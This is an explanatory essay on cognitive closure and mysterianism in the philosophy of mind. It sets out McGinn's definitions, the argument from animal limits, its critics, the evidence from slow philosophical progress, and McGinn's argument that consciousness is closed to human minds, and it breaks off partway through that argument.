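# Whether a Non-Human Intelligence Could Answer Philosophical Questions Closed to Human Minds

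## What it means for a question to be closed to a kind of mind

In the philosophy of mind, cognitive closure means that a mind can never understand something, however long it tries, because of the way it forms concepts. Some philosophers think human minds are closed to the answers to several old philosophical questions, including how the brain produces consciousness and what free choice consists in. On this view, the questions are sound and the answers may be quite ordinary, but humans are the wrong kind of thinker to find them. This leaves open whether another kind of thinker, such as an extraterrestrial or an artificial intelligence, could find them.

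### The definition

The British philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or understand that theory.

The definition applies to types of mind, so quantum mechanics is not closed to human minds just because a child or a particular adult cannot follow it. McGinn compares minds to bodies, which come in different shapes and suit some tasks better than others. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and a human may grasp things that a monkey cannot. These differences come from a mind's cognitive architecture, the built-in structure by which it takes in information, forms concepts and draws inferences.

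A mind can recognise a question and still be unable to form the answer, because the way it forms concepts limits which concepts it can have. McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary creature that has a "Humean mind", named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that every idea is a copy of some earlier impression. A creature whose mind worked this way could have no concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder as it gets hotter, and wonder why, but it could never form the explanation, which involves molecules.

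Being closed to a kind of mind does not make a thing less real. Electrons exist even though monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron.

A mind might also have all the concepts it needs to answer a question and still be unable to answer it. McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, distinguishes the concepts a mind can have from what it can do with them, which depends on things like memory, attention and the ability to combine concepts into an explanatory theory. Kukla (1993), in *Epistemic boundedness*, similarly says that a hypothesis may be out of reach because the mind has no concepts to express it, or because of limits on how it combines concepts, on how it arrives at explanations, or on the machinery that runs it. The difference matters in practice because paper and computers make up for a poor memory, but it is much less clear what would make up for a missing concept.

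### What closure is not

Many questions will stay unanswered because the evidence was never recorded or is out of reach. Nobody counted the people standing in the Roman Forum on a given morning, for example, and some stars are too far away to study. McGinn distinguishes these questions from those closed to our kind of mind. In his view, the structure of our concept-forming apparatus keeps us from grasping the property that explains consciousness, rather than the property being too distant, small, large or complex for us.

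Lack of time is also different from closure, although the distinction is not always clear. The linguist Noam Chomsky, whom McGinn quotes, allows that there may be theories people could understand in principle but would never construct in practice, because the human mind would try too many other hypotheses first. Humans would not be closed to such a theory, but they would never have it unless a differently organised intelligence found it sooner and passed it on.

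Limits of perception are easier to tell apart from closure. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have a good theory of it because they can form hypotheses about things they do not observe. The limits of the senses set the limits of thought only for something like the Humean mind.

McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, also describes a weaker condition than closure, which he calls bias. He compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a gadget for each kind of job. Some jobs can only be done badly and slowly, with a gadget made for something else, and others cannot be done with any gadget on the knife. Bias makes a question very hard, but it amounts to closure only when nothing else in the mind can compensate. McGinn leans towards closure to explain why philosophy is so hard, but he leaves much of his discussion neutral between the two. A reader who finds closure too strong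 could accept bias instead, in which case humans might eventually reach the answers, with or without help.

### Relative and absolute closure

McGinn calls a question absolutely closed if no possible mind could answer it, and relatively closed if some kinds of mind could in principle answer it but others could not. His example is the armadillo, which cannot solve elementary arithmetic problems, though humans can. He supposes that most closure is relative, but he calls it an open question whether the problem of consciousness is absolutely insoluble and says he would not be surprised if it were.

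Whether it is worth looking beyond human beings for an answer depends on this distinction. A non-human intelligence would fail at an absolutely closed question just as we do. Even a conclusive argument that humans cannot answer a question does not settle which kind of closure applies. To settle that, we need to know exactly what stops us and whether it would stop every other kind of mind.

### Problems, mysteries, illusions and issues

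In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn sorts the questions a creature may face into four kinds, following Chomsky on the first two. A problem is a question the creature can in principle answer, like those of everyday life and much of science. A mystery is an equally genuine question about an equally natural subject, but the creature lacks the capacity to answer it. An illusion is a pseudo-question, or a question whose wording suggests a kind of answer that does not exist. An issue is a question, typically about values, that creatures may dispute but no scientific theory could settle, as in ethics and politics.

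In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gives an example of a question that rests on a confusion: what time is it on the Sun when it is three o'clock in Omaha? Clock time depends on how a place on Earth is turned towards the Sun, so the Sun has no time of day, and anyone who understands this has nothing left to find out. Fodor doubts that our trouble with consciousness is a confusion of that sort.

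Whether a question is a problem or a mystery depends on who is asking. McGinn points out that if every creature able to understand steam engines vanished, the engines would not become inherently mysterious. One species' problems might even be another's mysteries, and vice versa. Chomsky imagined a Martian scientist who finds it trivial to explain how people use language freely and creatively, which humans have failed to explain, but who cannot begin to comprehend how every human child learns to speak.

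McGinn lists some signs that a question is a mystery: people make no progress on it for generations, and the subject's complexity or remoteness does not obviously explain why; they feel that they lack the concepts they need; the same unsatisfactory options keep recurring; and they are tempted to declare the question bogus. He claims only that these are *prima facie* evidence, which seems right, because people who had spent centuries on a confused question would show much the same signs.

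McGinn's *Problems in Philosophy* illustrates this kind of closure with a parable about intelligent beings who cannot form the idea of a gap inside an object. They understand that there is space between boulders, but they cannot help thinking of each boulder as continuous all the way through. Sooner or later they ask how an object can break into pieces or shrink under pressure. Suppose atomic theory gives the only answer: objects consist of smaller parts with empty space between them, so the parts can separate or move closer together. A human schoolchild could tell them this fairly simple piece of science, but the continuous-thinkers, as McGinn calls them, will never work it out. To them, division and compression will look like deep philosophical puzzles. Some may conclude that compression is a miracle or a brute fact with no explanation, and others may begin to doubt the whole idea of a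 material object.

The story makes the predicament easy to imagine, but it is not evidence that humans are in it, because McGinn stipulates the beings' deficit. It is also unclear why creatures who understand both gaps and insides could not combine the two ideas. McGinn says only that a quirk of their conceptual system prevents it. Much of the disagreement about closure is over whether any real mind could have such a stubborn quirk.

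### Consciousness, free will and meaning

Three questions come up most often as candidates.

The problem of consciousness is that certain brain states seem to be enough to produce experience, but nothing we know about nerve cells explains why. A solution would identify what McGinn calls property P, the unknown natural property of the brain that accounts for the link.

The problem of free will is that a choice seems unfree if earlier events and the laws of nature settle it, and seems merely random if nothing settles it. A solution would explain what the power to choose otherwise could be, given that neither case obviously allows it.

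A word such as "red" applies to every red thing there has been or will be, most of which the speaker will never meet, so some uses of the word are correct and others are mistaken. The problem of meaning is to explain what about a finite speaker ties the word to all those things and to nothing else.

In 1989 McGinn counted only consciousness among the mysteries. He thought the concept of free will was incoherent, which would make the question of free will closer to an illusion. By 1993, "after some vacillation", he had adopted a wider view he called transcendental naturalism, the view that philosophical questions of this sort concern ordinary natural facts which our minds are not built to explain. So even McGinn, who drew up the four kinds of question, has moved one of his main examples from one kind to another.

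### A short history

The idea is much older than the name. In the seventeenth century John Locke held that only divine revelation could teach us how material objects produce perceptions in our minds, and that the true science of matter was also beyond us. McGinn, who counts him as a forerunner, admits that Locke now looks wrong about matter, which is a reason for caution with any such verdict. A century later Immanuel Kant argued that we can think of the will as free but can never know that it is. Victorian scientists such as Thomas Huxley and John Tyndall called the link between brain and consciousness unaccountable or unthinkable, as McGinn recounts in *The Deep Problem of Consciousness*. The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond went further in *Ignoramos et ignorabimus* (1872), arguing that even a mind able to build a second Caesar atom by atom would not understand how those atoms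 came to think. This is close to a claim of absolute closure, but it rests on his assumption that the most complete knowledge we can expect of a material system is knowledge of where its parts are and how they move.

McGinn blames behaviourism, which studied the mind only through outward behaviour, for the neglect of the subject in much of the twentieth century. Chomsky revived it in the 1970s by arguing that the mind is a biological system, strong in some areas and therefore weak in others. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the thesis that our make-up limits the kinds of problem we can solve. Thomas Nagel defended the possibility of properties that humans can never grasp, though he was more hopeful than McGinn about consciousness. In 1991 Owen Flanagan labelled McGinn and others "the new mysterians", after the rock group Question Mark and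 the Mysterians, and mysterianism became the usual word for the view that humans cannot solve the problem of consciousness because of the kind of mind they have. McGinn, in *Mysterianism Revisited*, complains that the label makes its holders sound like mystics, but he keeps it. Pavlov (2024), in *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*, reviews new contributions to both sides of the continuing debate.

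### What it would be to resolve a question

People who ask whether another kind of mind could resolve such questions may be asking whether it could reach the true answer, show that the question is confused, prove its answer to others, or make others understand the answer.

Suppose a human chemist visits the continuous-thinkers. She already knows the answer to their question about compression, whether or not she tells them. There is nothing wrong with the question, so she cannot treat it like the one about the time on the Sun.

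McGinn answers the question in the title of his 1989 paper with "No and Yes". We cannot find property P, but we can stop thinking of consciousness as a miracle once we accept that it must have a natural explanation we cannot reach. Accepting this removes only the impression of something eerie in the world. The question about the brain still has a true but unknown answer, so McGinn is not exposing a confusion in the question, though his claim is easy to mistake for that.

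The chemist could, in a sense, prove to the continuous-thinkers that she is right. She could predict how far each gas and metal will shrink under a given pressure, and they could measure it. After enough successes, they would have good evidence for her theory and would be foolish to doubt her, even though they could not form the theory's central idea.

In McGinn's parable, the chemist cannot make the continuous-thinkers understand. But McGinn remarks that understanding a theory is not the same as understanding what the theory is about. The continuous-thinkers could perhaps learn the chemist's equations, use them, and even derive new predictions from them without realizing that the equations describe empty space.

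## The argument from animal limits to human limits

The most general reason for thinking that some questions are closed to human minds is that other animals' minds clearly have such limits, and ours is an animal mind too. Chomsky's favourite example is that rats can learn some quite complicated mazes, but no amount of training will teach them to turn right only at prime-numbered forks.

### The analogy

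The argument runs as follows.

1. Every other animal has a mind that cannot grasp certain things, however much time or training it gets. Rats cannot grasp prime numbers, and monkeys cannot grasp electrons.
2. These limits come from the animal's cognitive architecture, which is a product of evolution.
3. The human mind is also a product of evolution and has an architecture of its own.
4. So the human mind probably has limits of the same kind, and there are truths it cannot grasp.

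The argument from animal limits to human limits is an analogy, so it makes its conclusion probable at best, and only if animal and human minds are alike in the relevant ways. It also doesn't identify which truths are beyond our reach.

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) report an evolutionary argument for limits on human understanding by the psychologist Steven Pinker, but reject its conclusion. Pinker argues that natural selection favours whatever works well enough in an animal's surroundings, and does not favour abilities that bring no advantage. If our ancestors could raise children without understanding the universe at large, we should not expect to have the brainpower to understand it. Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. They argue that brains use a lot of energy, so ours would not have grown so large unless they enabled us to understand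 the world.

Neither argument settles much. Our ancestors needed to understand tools, animals and each other, and someone could be good at all of that and hopeless at everything else. But they didn't need particle physics or evolutionary biology either, and their descendants worked those out with much the same brains.

McGinn also has a more cautious argument that doesn't rely on a comparison with animals. If the world exists independently of our minds, nothing guarantees that we can form a concept of everything in it. Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts this but points out that it shows only that closure is possible. We would need further reasons to think that some feature of the world is actually closed to us, and to identify which.

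### Why a structured mind might have to have limits

A further reason, from Chomsky and Fodor, is that the structure that lets a mind learn at all also restricts what it can learn. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out both of their arguments before criticising them.

Chomsky's argument draws on his work on language. Young children master the grammar of their first language even though the speech they hear is too limited to reveal all its rules. Chomsky proposes that they are born with a Universal Grammar, a set of principles that permits only some of the theoretically possible grammars. Children can learn quickly because they never have to consider the rest. For the same reason, they could not pick up a language with a grammar these principles exclude, although a creature born with different principles might find that language easy.

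Chomsky suspects that something similar is true of science. He supposes that humans have a "science-forming faculty", meaning whatever mental abilities we use in scientific inquiry, and that this faculty lets us reach some theories but not others. Alien scientists with a different faculty might reach true theories that we never could. He regards the existence of such limits as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

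The comparison with language supports a weaker conclusion than Chomsky draws. Vlerick notes that Universal Grammar rules out only learning an alien language the way young children learn their first. Adult linguists might still work out its grammar slowly, which in McGinn's terms would make the human limitation a bias rather than closure.

Fodor argues for epistemic boundedness without mentioning evolution. He says that anything that can think and learn must have some structure of its own. A brick has almost none, and it has no beliefs. But Fodor finds it hard to see how a mind could have a definite structure that didn't limit which beliefs it can have. He concludes that there are bound to be thoughts humans are not equipped to think.

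If this argument works, it applies to every mind, including an extraterrestrial's or a machine's, so a non-human intelligence would also have questions closed to it, though not necessarily the same ones as ours. In his London Review of Books piece on McGinn, Fodor says that we may not be smart enough for the problem of consciousness, or may be "smart in the wrong way", and adds that these may amount to the same thing. The difference matters here because a mind like ours but quicker would help only in the first case.

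Vlerick accepts that our minds have a structure that limits how we can think. He denies that this puts any part of the world beyond us, because there may be more than one way to represent the same thing. Someone who knew only Roman numerals could not write "1,000,000" as we do, but could still refer to the number, count up to it and prove things about it. Similarly, there may be alien theories we could never understand about things we can describe well in our own terms. Fodor's argument needs the further claim that some things can be represented only in ways closed to us. That claim may be true, but it does not follow from the fact that our minds have a structure. Vlerick does not claim to have shown that nothing is closed to human minds.

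### Can we understand a question and be closed to its answer?

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel, both quoted in *A Study on McGinn's Mysterianism* (Işıkgil 2016), object to the analogy itself. Dennett points out that a monkey cannot understand the question about electrons any more than the answer: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." Kriegel says the same of rats and trigonometry. Humans understand the questions about consciousness and free will, at least well enough to be puzzled by them. Dennett thinks we have no evidence that human closure is even likely until someone produces a clear case of an animal or person who is baffled by a question but could not be helped by the true answer.

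Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, defends the analogy by distinguishing two reasons an animal may be closed to something. As Işıkgil explains, a dog cannot grasp that today is Tuesday because it has no language in which to raise the matter. But language is irrelevant to a colour-blind animal's trouble with redness, since the animal could not detect redness even if it could ask about it, and a dog can recognise smells without asking questions. If some animal limits do not come from a lack of language, then having language does not show that humans are free of such limits.

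This answers the objection as Dennett and Kriegel put it, but colour blindness is a weak example. It is a limit of the senses, and people have overcome many such limits by forming theories, as they did with ultraviolet light. The analogy needs an animal held back by something other than its senses or its lack of language. The rat in the prime-number maze may be a better example. It can see every fork and can want the food at the end without understanding a question about primes, but it fails because it cannot form the rule.

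Kriegel also argues, more ambitiously, that nobody can understand a question without understanding its possible answers. To understand "Does John love Mary?", for example, you must understand its only two possible answers, "John loves Mary" and "John does not love Mary". Kriegel thinks the same holds for "What is John's weight?", which you can't understand unless you can understand "John weighs 150 pounds". He accepts that humans may remain ignorant of many things, but says this is never because they lack the concepts.

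In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioğlu (2017) replies to Kriegel with counterexamples, several of which Işıkgil reports. Someone who can count only to ten, or who has heard of kilograms but not of pounds, can wonder what John weighs without understanding the answer "150 pounds". More generally, you need only the concept of an F to ask "What is an F?", but to understand the answer "An F is a G" you also need the concept of a G, which you may not have.

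Demircioğlu seems to be right. The answers to a yes-or-no question use the same concepts as the question, which is why Kriegel's first example is convincing. Questions about what something is, or how it works, are different, because someone can understand them without having the concepts their answers require. The person who has never heard of pounds is an example of this, though not a case of closure, since that person could learn about them. Closure is therefore more plausible for some philosophical questions than for others. Anyone can understand the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether we have free will. If anything about free will is beyond us, it is how free will could be possible, or how to tell which answer is right.

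McGinn described a mind in this position several years before Dennett and Kriegel wrote. His creature with a Humean mind can wonder about the pressure of a heated gas but can never form the concept of a molecule. He expects that such a creature, if curious and fairly intelligent, would be permanently mystified by the physical world. This description is coherent, so understanding a question does not guarantee being able to understand its answer.

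But Dennett asked for a real case, and the Humean mind is imaginary. McGinn suggests that dogs and monkeys may have minds of this kind, but he gives no evidence that they are puzzled by anything they cannot explain. His other example is children, who often understand a problem before they can understand its solution. With time and teaching, however, children can usually come to understand the solution too.

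McGinn's later essay *Interrogative Closure* gives a separate name to questions that a mind cannot even ask. Most of the animal examples are of this kind, since as far as anyone knows no monkey has ever wondered about electrons. So the analogy mainly supports the idea that there are truths we will never think to ask about. That idea is easy to believe, but it doesn't cover philosophical questions, which we do ask. The case that some of these are closed to us would be stronger with an example of a real creature that can ask a question but can never understand the answer, and nobody seems to have found one.

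### Theories that nobody finds intuitive

The word "understand" is also ambiguous. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish being unable to produce a true theory of something from being unable to grasp that theory intuitively once we have it. In the second condition, which they call psychological closure, a person can state the theory and use it correctly but can never imagine how it could be true.

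Their main example is quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things. According to this theory, a particle can be in two places at once, which nobody can comfortably picture. Physicists can still predict extremely accurately how such particles behave. The physicist Richard Feynman, an expert on the theory, said that nobody understands it. Boudry and colleagues give a simpler example from geometry, the tesseract, a four-dimensional counterpart of the cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but they cannot picture it as they can a cube.

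An intuitive theory can also be false. For centuries people found it natural to think that the Sun goes round the Earth, and they understood the astronomy built on that idea.

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses the two conditions. He claims that humans cannot arrive at the true theory of consciousness, but much of his support for this is a description of how bewildered we feel when we think about consciousness. This bewilderment might be a sign of psychological closure, in which case we could still find the theory, much as we found quantum mechanics. The bewilderment might not even be permanent. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that people once found it just as hard to believe that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

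The criticism is partly right, because McGinn himself places the stranger parts of quantum theory just inside the limits of human understanding and so cannot treat bafflement as proof of closure. But another of his arguments about consciousness concerns how we form concepts of the brain and does not depend on how baffled we feel. The comparison with physics also has a weakness. Physicists accept quantum mechanics despite its strangeness because its predictions keep coming true, and it is not obvious what would give us a similar reason to accept an equally strange theory of free will.

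### Minds with tools

Boudry and colleagues argue that human limits should be judged by what many brains can do together, with all their equipment, rather than inferred from the individual human brain. A rat in a maze has only its own brain to rely on, whereas people have pooled their efforts and used tools in their inquiries for thousands of years.

Some of this equipment, such as Geiger counters and radio telescopes, extends the senses by turning things we cannot perceive into readings that we can. Writing extends memory, and mathematical models let scientists study the climate, which has too many interacting parts for anyone to keep in mind. Division of labour extends understanding. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but the physicists involved understand it between them. Boudry and colleagues stress that people can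 combine these aids in endless ways and keep inventing new ones.

In *Why philosophers believe we've reached peak human intelligence* (The Next Web, 2019), Boudry illustrates the point by imagining extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago to assess what humans might come to know. They find no writing, mathematics or scientific instruments. They report that most of the cosmos is beyond these apes, who can never conceive of curved space-time because evolution has built flat geometry into their brains. The report would have been quite wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since.

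McGinn uses people of roughly that period to make the opposite point. He asks readers to imagine someone claiming that Cro-Magnon man could know everything, to show how rash it is to make that claim about humans today. But the Cro-Magnons were modern humans, and with enough centuries of schooling and record-keeping they could presumably have learned relativity. The example therefore supports Boudry's argument better than McGinn's. Rats, by contrast, can understand no more today than they could then.

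The most serious weakness in the analogy seems to be that humans have overcome many of their apparent limits, while other animals' limits have stayed fixed. It does not follow that humans will overcome all of them. Tools make up for the everyday weaknesses McGinn lists in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, such as a short attention span and trouble with long sentences, but they may not supply a missing concept. Curved space-time gives some hope, since physicists reached the concept through mathematics rather than by picturing it, but one may doubt whether mathematics would do the same for the concept of free will.

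Boudry and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to anyone who says that we will never be able to answer a question. That person should have to show that no possible combination of tools would help. This is a reasonable demand of McGinn, who says flatly that we cannot solve the problem of consciousness, but too much to ask of someone who says only that some questions may well be closed to us. The optimists also cannot say which tools would answer the questions that interest philosophers. Some of them rely instead on the general principle that any mind able to explain or compute enough can eventually understand whatever another mind can.

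Boudry and colleagues also doubt that we would ever reach a definite limit. They think it more likely that each advance would take more effort than the last, so that inquiry would slow down without stopping. In that case no question would be closed to us in McGinn's sense, though we might never reach some answers in practice.

### Slow progress as evidence

People have worked on some philosophical questions for more than two thousand years without settling them. McGinn calls this failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

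In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) argues that philosophers have not come to agree on true answers to the big questions nearly as much as mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have in their own fields. He grants that philosophers have made many other kinds of progress. They have better arguments than their predecessors, see more of the options, and have refuted some specific theories.

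Part of his evidence comes from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which put thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, most of them in the English-speaking tradition. About 47 per cent replied. The answers below are on consciousness, free will and meaning, the three most common candidates for closure, or on the nearest question in the survey. Answers on the existence of the external world are included for comparison.

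| Question | Most popular view | Rival views | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 57% | No: 27% | 16% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism: 59% | Yes, but it is not compatible with determinism: 14%. No: 12% | 15% |
| Does what a thought is about depend partly on things outside the thinker? | Yes: 51% | No: 20% | 29% |
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes: 82% | We cannot know: 5%. Reality is mental: 4% | 9% |

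A single view had more than 80 per cent support on only one of the thirty questions, the one about the external world. On 23 of the questions, no view reached 60 per cent.

A single survey cannot show whether philosophers are moving toward agreement, and Chalmers says we would need similar surveys from 1809 and 1909 to find out. As a rough substitute, he compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten by 2014 and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and philosophers have not reached general agreement on any of its problems.

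Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that an opponent can reject without paying much of a price. Mathematicians can start from axioms, and scientists from observations, that hardly anyone in the field would deny. Chalmers then considers seven deeper explanations for why philosophers agree so little:

- When people find a reliable way to answer a philosophical question, it becomes part of a new science, as happened with physics and psychology, and philosophers are left with the rest.
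- Some of the questions, perhaps including those of ethics, have no objectively true answer to agree on.
- Philosophers use words such as "free will" in different senses and talk past each other.
- Philosophical claims are further removed from clear data than most scientific ones.
- The profession rewards disagreement, and philosophers grow attached to their own views.
- Something about human psychology prevents us from recognising philosophical truths.
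- Our ancestors gained nothing from being good at philosophy, so we did not evolve to be good at it.

Chalmers thinks that all of these explanations may be partly right, but that even together they do not fully account for the disagreement. Several have obvious gaps. For example, our ancestors gained nothing from abstract mathematics either, yet mathematicians do reach agreement. He thinks a full explanation would have to cover both what is special about philosophical questions and what about us makes them hard to settle.

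Closure would be one version of the psychological explanation, but the other explanations account for much of the disagreement without it. Closure also differs from disagreement, because if a question is closed to us, none of us has the answer, whether or not we agree. When philosophers are divided, one group may be right but unable to convince the others. If the 59 per cent who think free will is compatible with determinism are correct and can explain why, the question is not closed to humans, however long the argument goes on.

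The record of failure on consciousness is also shorter than it looks. Arias Domínguez (2019) points out in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that cognitive scientists largely avoided the subject until well into the 1980s. McGinn published his conclusion in 1989, when the scientific study of consciousness had barely begun.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues for human limits from the slow progress of philosophy. Answering the big questions, he supposes, takes a certain level of ability. If we were far above that level, we would have answered them by now. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were only just at that level, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that such coincidences seem to be common. Humans are apparently only just able to do advanced mathematics and science, yet over time they have answered an enormous range of questions in both. We may have crossed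 a threshold of ability that lets us slowly answer a great many questions, which may or may not include those of philosophy.

Chalmers sees no strong reason to favour either view, and he recommends that philosophers carry on as if the questions were within human reach. He adds that if van Inwagen and McGinn are right, people might still get answers by enhancing their own intelligence or building artificial minds that surpass it.

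## Why consciousness might be closed to us

Even if the comparison with animals worked, we could not use it to identify which questions are beyond us. In a 1989 paper, McGinn argues separately that one of them is how the brain produces consciousness. His argument is based on the particular ways in which people learn about minds and brains.

### The argument in outline

McGinn reasons as follows.

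1. The brain has some natural property, P, that explains how it produces consciousness.
2. We could form a concept of P only through introspection, which means attending to our own experience, or by studying the brain.
3. Through introspection we learn about our experiences, but not about how they depend on the brain.
4. When we observe a brain we perceive only spatial properties, such as shape and movement, and no spatial property could make it intelligible that the brain is conscious.
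5. When we infer things we cannot perceive from things we can, we reach only more properties of the same general kind.
6. So P is closed to us, although there is nothing miraculous about it.

According to Arias Domínguez, by 2004 McGinn thought he had only set out his intuition that the problem is insoluble, not proved this conclusion. The steps of his argument are still worth testing, because they are the only support for the conclusion beyond that intuition.

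### Why there should be a property P

Changes in the brain cause changes in experience. When a dentist numbs a nerve, for example, the pain stops. McGinn finds it implausible that such connections are brute facts with no explanation, and he rejects miraculous explanations. He compares consciousness with life, which developed from lifeless matter. It was reasonable to expect a natural explanation of that development before anyone had one.

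In the London Review of Books, Fodor distinguishes the case of life from that of consciousness. To be alive is to have certain capacities, such as eating, healing and reproducing, so biologists could say what they had to explain without using the word "life". It is much less clear that any capacity depends on consciousness as such. Biology's success is therefore a weaker precedent than McGinn suggests, though this doesn't show that McGinn's property P does not exist.

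Fodor also asks how an explanation that only God can understand differs from no explanation at all. McGinn answers that believing in P saves us from calling consciousness a miracle or denying that it exists. That is a benefit of believing in P, not evidence that P exists. But the difference Fodor asks about matters to anyone who hopes another kind of mind could explain consciousness, because that mind could find an explanation only if there is one.

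McGinn thinks the answer may even be simple. Animals with small brains could probably feel pain long before any animal had language, so consciousness seems easier to evolve than language, yet we understand language better. He has kept to this view. Kuhn's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026, quotes a recent blog post in which McGinn calls consciousness "no more objectively amazing than fur or teeth" and attributes our trouble understanding it to a blind spot.

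McGinn's inference from the early evolution of consciousness is weak, because something can be easy to produce but hard to explain. People made fire long before chemists discovered oxygen and could explain it properly. His argument is stronger when he claims only that our bafflement is a poor guide to how complicated something is.

### Looking inward

Someone with toothache can notice that the pain throbs, gets worse with cold water and seems to come from the left side. But however closely they pay attention to the pain, they won't discover that it depends on nerve cells, let alone how. McGinn adds that thinking hard about the concept of pain won't help either, just as nobody could work out how life arose by analysing the word "life".

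This counts against some functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On their view, pain is the state that injuries typically cause and that typically makes people cry out and pull away. McGinn says that if our ordinary concept of pain already contained the explanation of how pain depends on the brain, it would be amazing that anyone had ever found this dependence a problem.

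Few of his critics seem to think that introspection alone could solve the problem. They are more interested in an argument he adds to this step.

### The bat argument

Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own calls. Many philosophers think that people cannot know what this is like for the bat, just as someone blind from birth cannot know what it is like to see red. A theory of how a bat's brain produces its echo experiences would have to mention those experiences, so we would need a concept of them to understand it. McGinn holds that we can form such a concept only if we have such experiences. We don't, so we could not understand the theory.

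He concludes that even if we solved the problem for ourselves, we could not solve it for bats or Martians. By the same reasoning, a Martian without any of our kinds of experience could not fully understand the theory that explained them.

In 1991, the philosopher Robert Kirk objected that McGinn was asking too much of a theory. Kirk argued that no theory can give people the concept of an experience they have never had, so a theory of bats failing to do this is not evidence of a fault in our minds. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* defends McGinn. It argues that McGinn is describing what it takes for us to understand a theory, and that a theory may be a good explanation even if we can't understand it. To understand a theory, we must already have its concepts or be able to get them from the theory. Students can get the concept of acceleration from Galileo's theory of motion,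 which defines it in terms of velocity and time, but nobody could define a bat's experience for us in that way.

If this defence works, there are two main ways to resist the bat argument. One is to deny that there are any special concepts of experience for the theory to use. The other is to say, as many functionalists do, that we can define such concepts in terms anyone could learn, such as causes and effects.

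De Léon (1995) raises another objection in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem*. The property that makes a brain conscious at all may not be the property that determines whether an experience is of an echo or a pain. If so, we might need only the concept of being conscious, which we have, to understand a theory of the first property. He admits that the two may not be so easy to separate, since perhaps nothing can be conscious without being conscious of something in particular.

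Finding P is also different from understanding the theory that explains how consciousness depends on it. De Léon thinks we might come across P without realising that it has anything to do with consciousness. Arias Domínguez gives a parallel from physics, where the standard theory of particles contains more than twenty quantities that physicists have measured but cannot explain. If consciousness is like this, the theory may be closed to us even though the property is not.

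The bat argument does not apply to the problem of explaining human consciousness, because we have concepts of our own experiences. McGinn needs a different argument to show that we cannot explain those experiences.

### Looking at the brain

A surgeon looking at a living brain sees its colour, shape and texture, but not what the patient is feeling. McGinn challenges his readers to name anything they could perceive in a brain that would make clear why its owner has experiences. He predicts that they will fail, just as they would if asked to name something they could see in a rock that would show it was conscious.

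McGinn's explanation is that our senses present everything as laid out in space. We can still explain why water is liquid, because water and its molecules are both in space, and a collection of molecules that slide past one another is a liquid. But a pain does not seem to consist of smaller things arranged in space, so he thinks no arrangement of parts could explain it.

De Léon cannot think of a suitable property either, but he does not accept that there is none. Failures of imagination have misled good scientists before. Arias Domínguez cites Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, who could imagine no source of energy for the stars except gravity and mocked the idea that there might be another. In 1920, after the discovery of radioactivity and much new theory, Arthur Eddington suggested that the source was nuclear fusion. Arias Domínguez also points out that electricity and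 magnetism seemed unconnected until nineteenth-century physicists showed by experiment and theory how they were related.

McGinn could reply that these cases are easier than his. A compass needle moves when someone switches on a current in a nearby wire, so electricity and magnetism both show up as movements in space. Explaining starlight required a new source of energy, but Kelvin already understood energy. Neither discovery explained something that seemed to be outside space. That is a fair reply, but it relies on how consciousness *seems*.

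McGinn later cast some doubt on this step. In his 1999 book *The Mysterious Flame* (summarised and criticised in Garcia 2000, *Minds sans Miracles*), he speculates that space may be very different from what we suppose, and that consciousness may fit into space as it really is. A spatial property could then explain consciousness, though not one that fits our present idea of space. Physicists have changed their idea of space before. McGinn would say that this change is beyond us, but step 4 doesn't show that it is.

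### Inferring what we cannot see

McGinn recognizes that science describes many things nobody can perceive. To rule out reaching P by inference, he relies on what he calls a principle of homogeneity, which he gives in a simple version and a looser one.

In the simple version of the argument, we form concepts of unobserved things by analogy with things we observe. For example, we think of a molecule as like a pebble but much smaller. Any concept we formed by analogy with the visible parts of the brain would explain consciousness no better than those parts do.

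The looser version allows scientists any concept they need to explain what they observe. But what they observe in a brain is physical, such as cells firing and blood flowing, and McGinn holds that everything physical has a purely physical explanation. Scientists therefore never need to mention consciousness to explain their observations. And if they don't need consciousness, he argues, they will never have a reason to introduce P, the property that explains consciousness.

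The simple version is wrong about physics. The concept of curved space-time came from advanced geometry, as Arias Domínguez notes, and fields and quantum states are not small copies of visible things either. If homogeneity in this sense limited human thought, physicists could not have arrived at any of these concepts.

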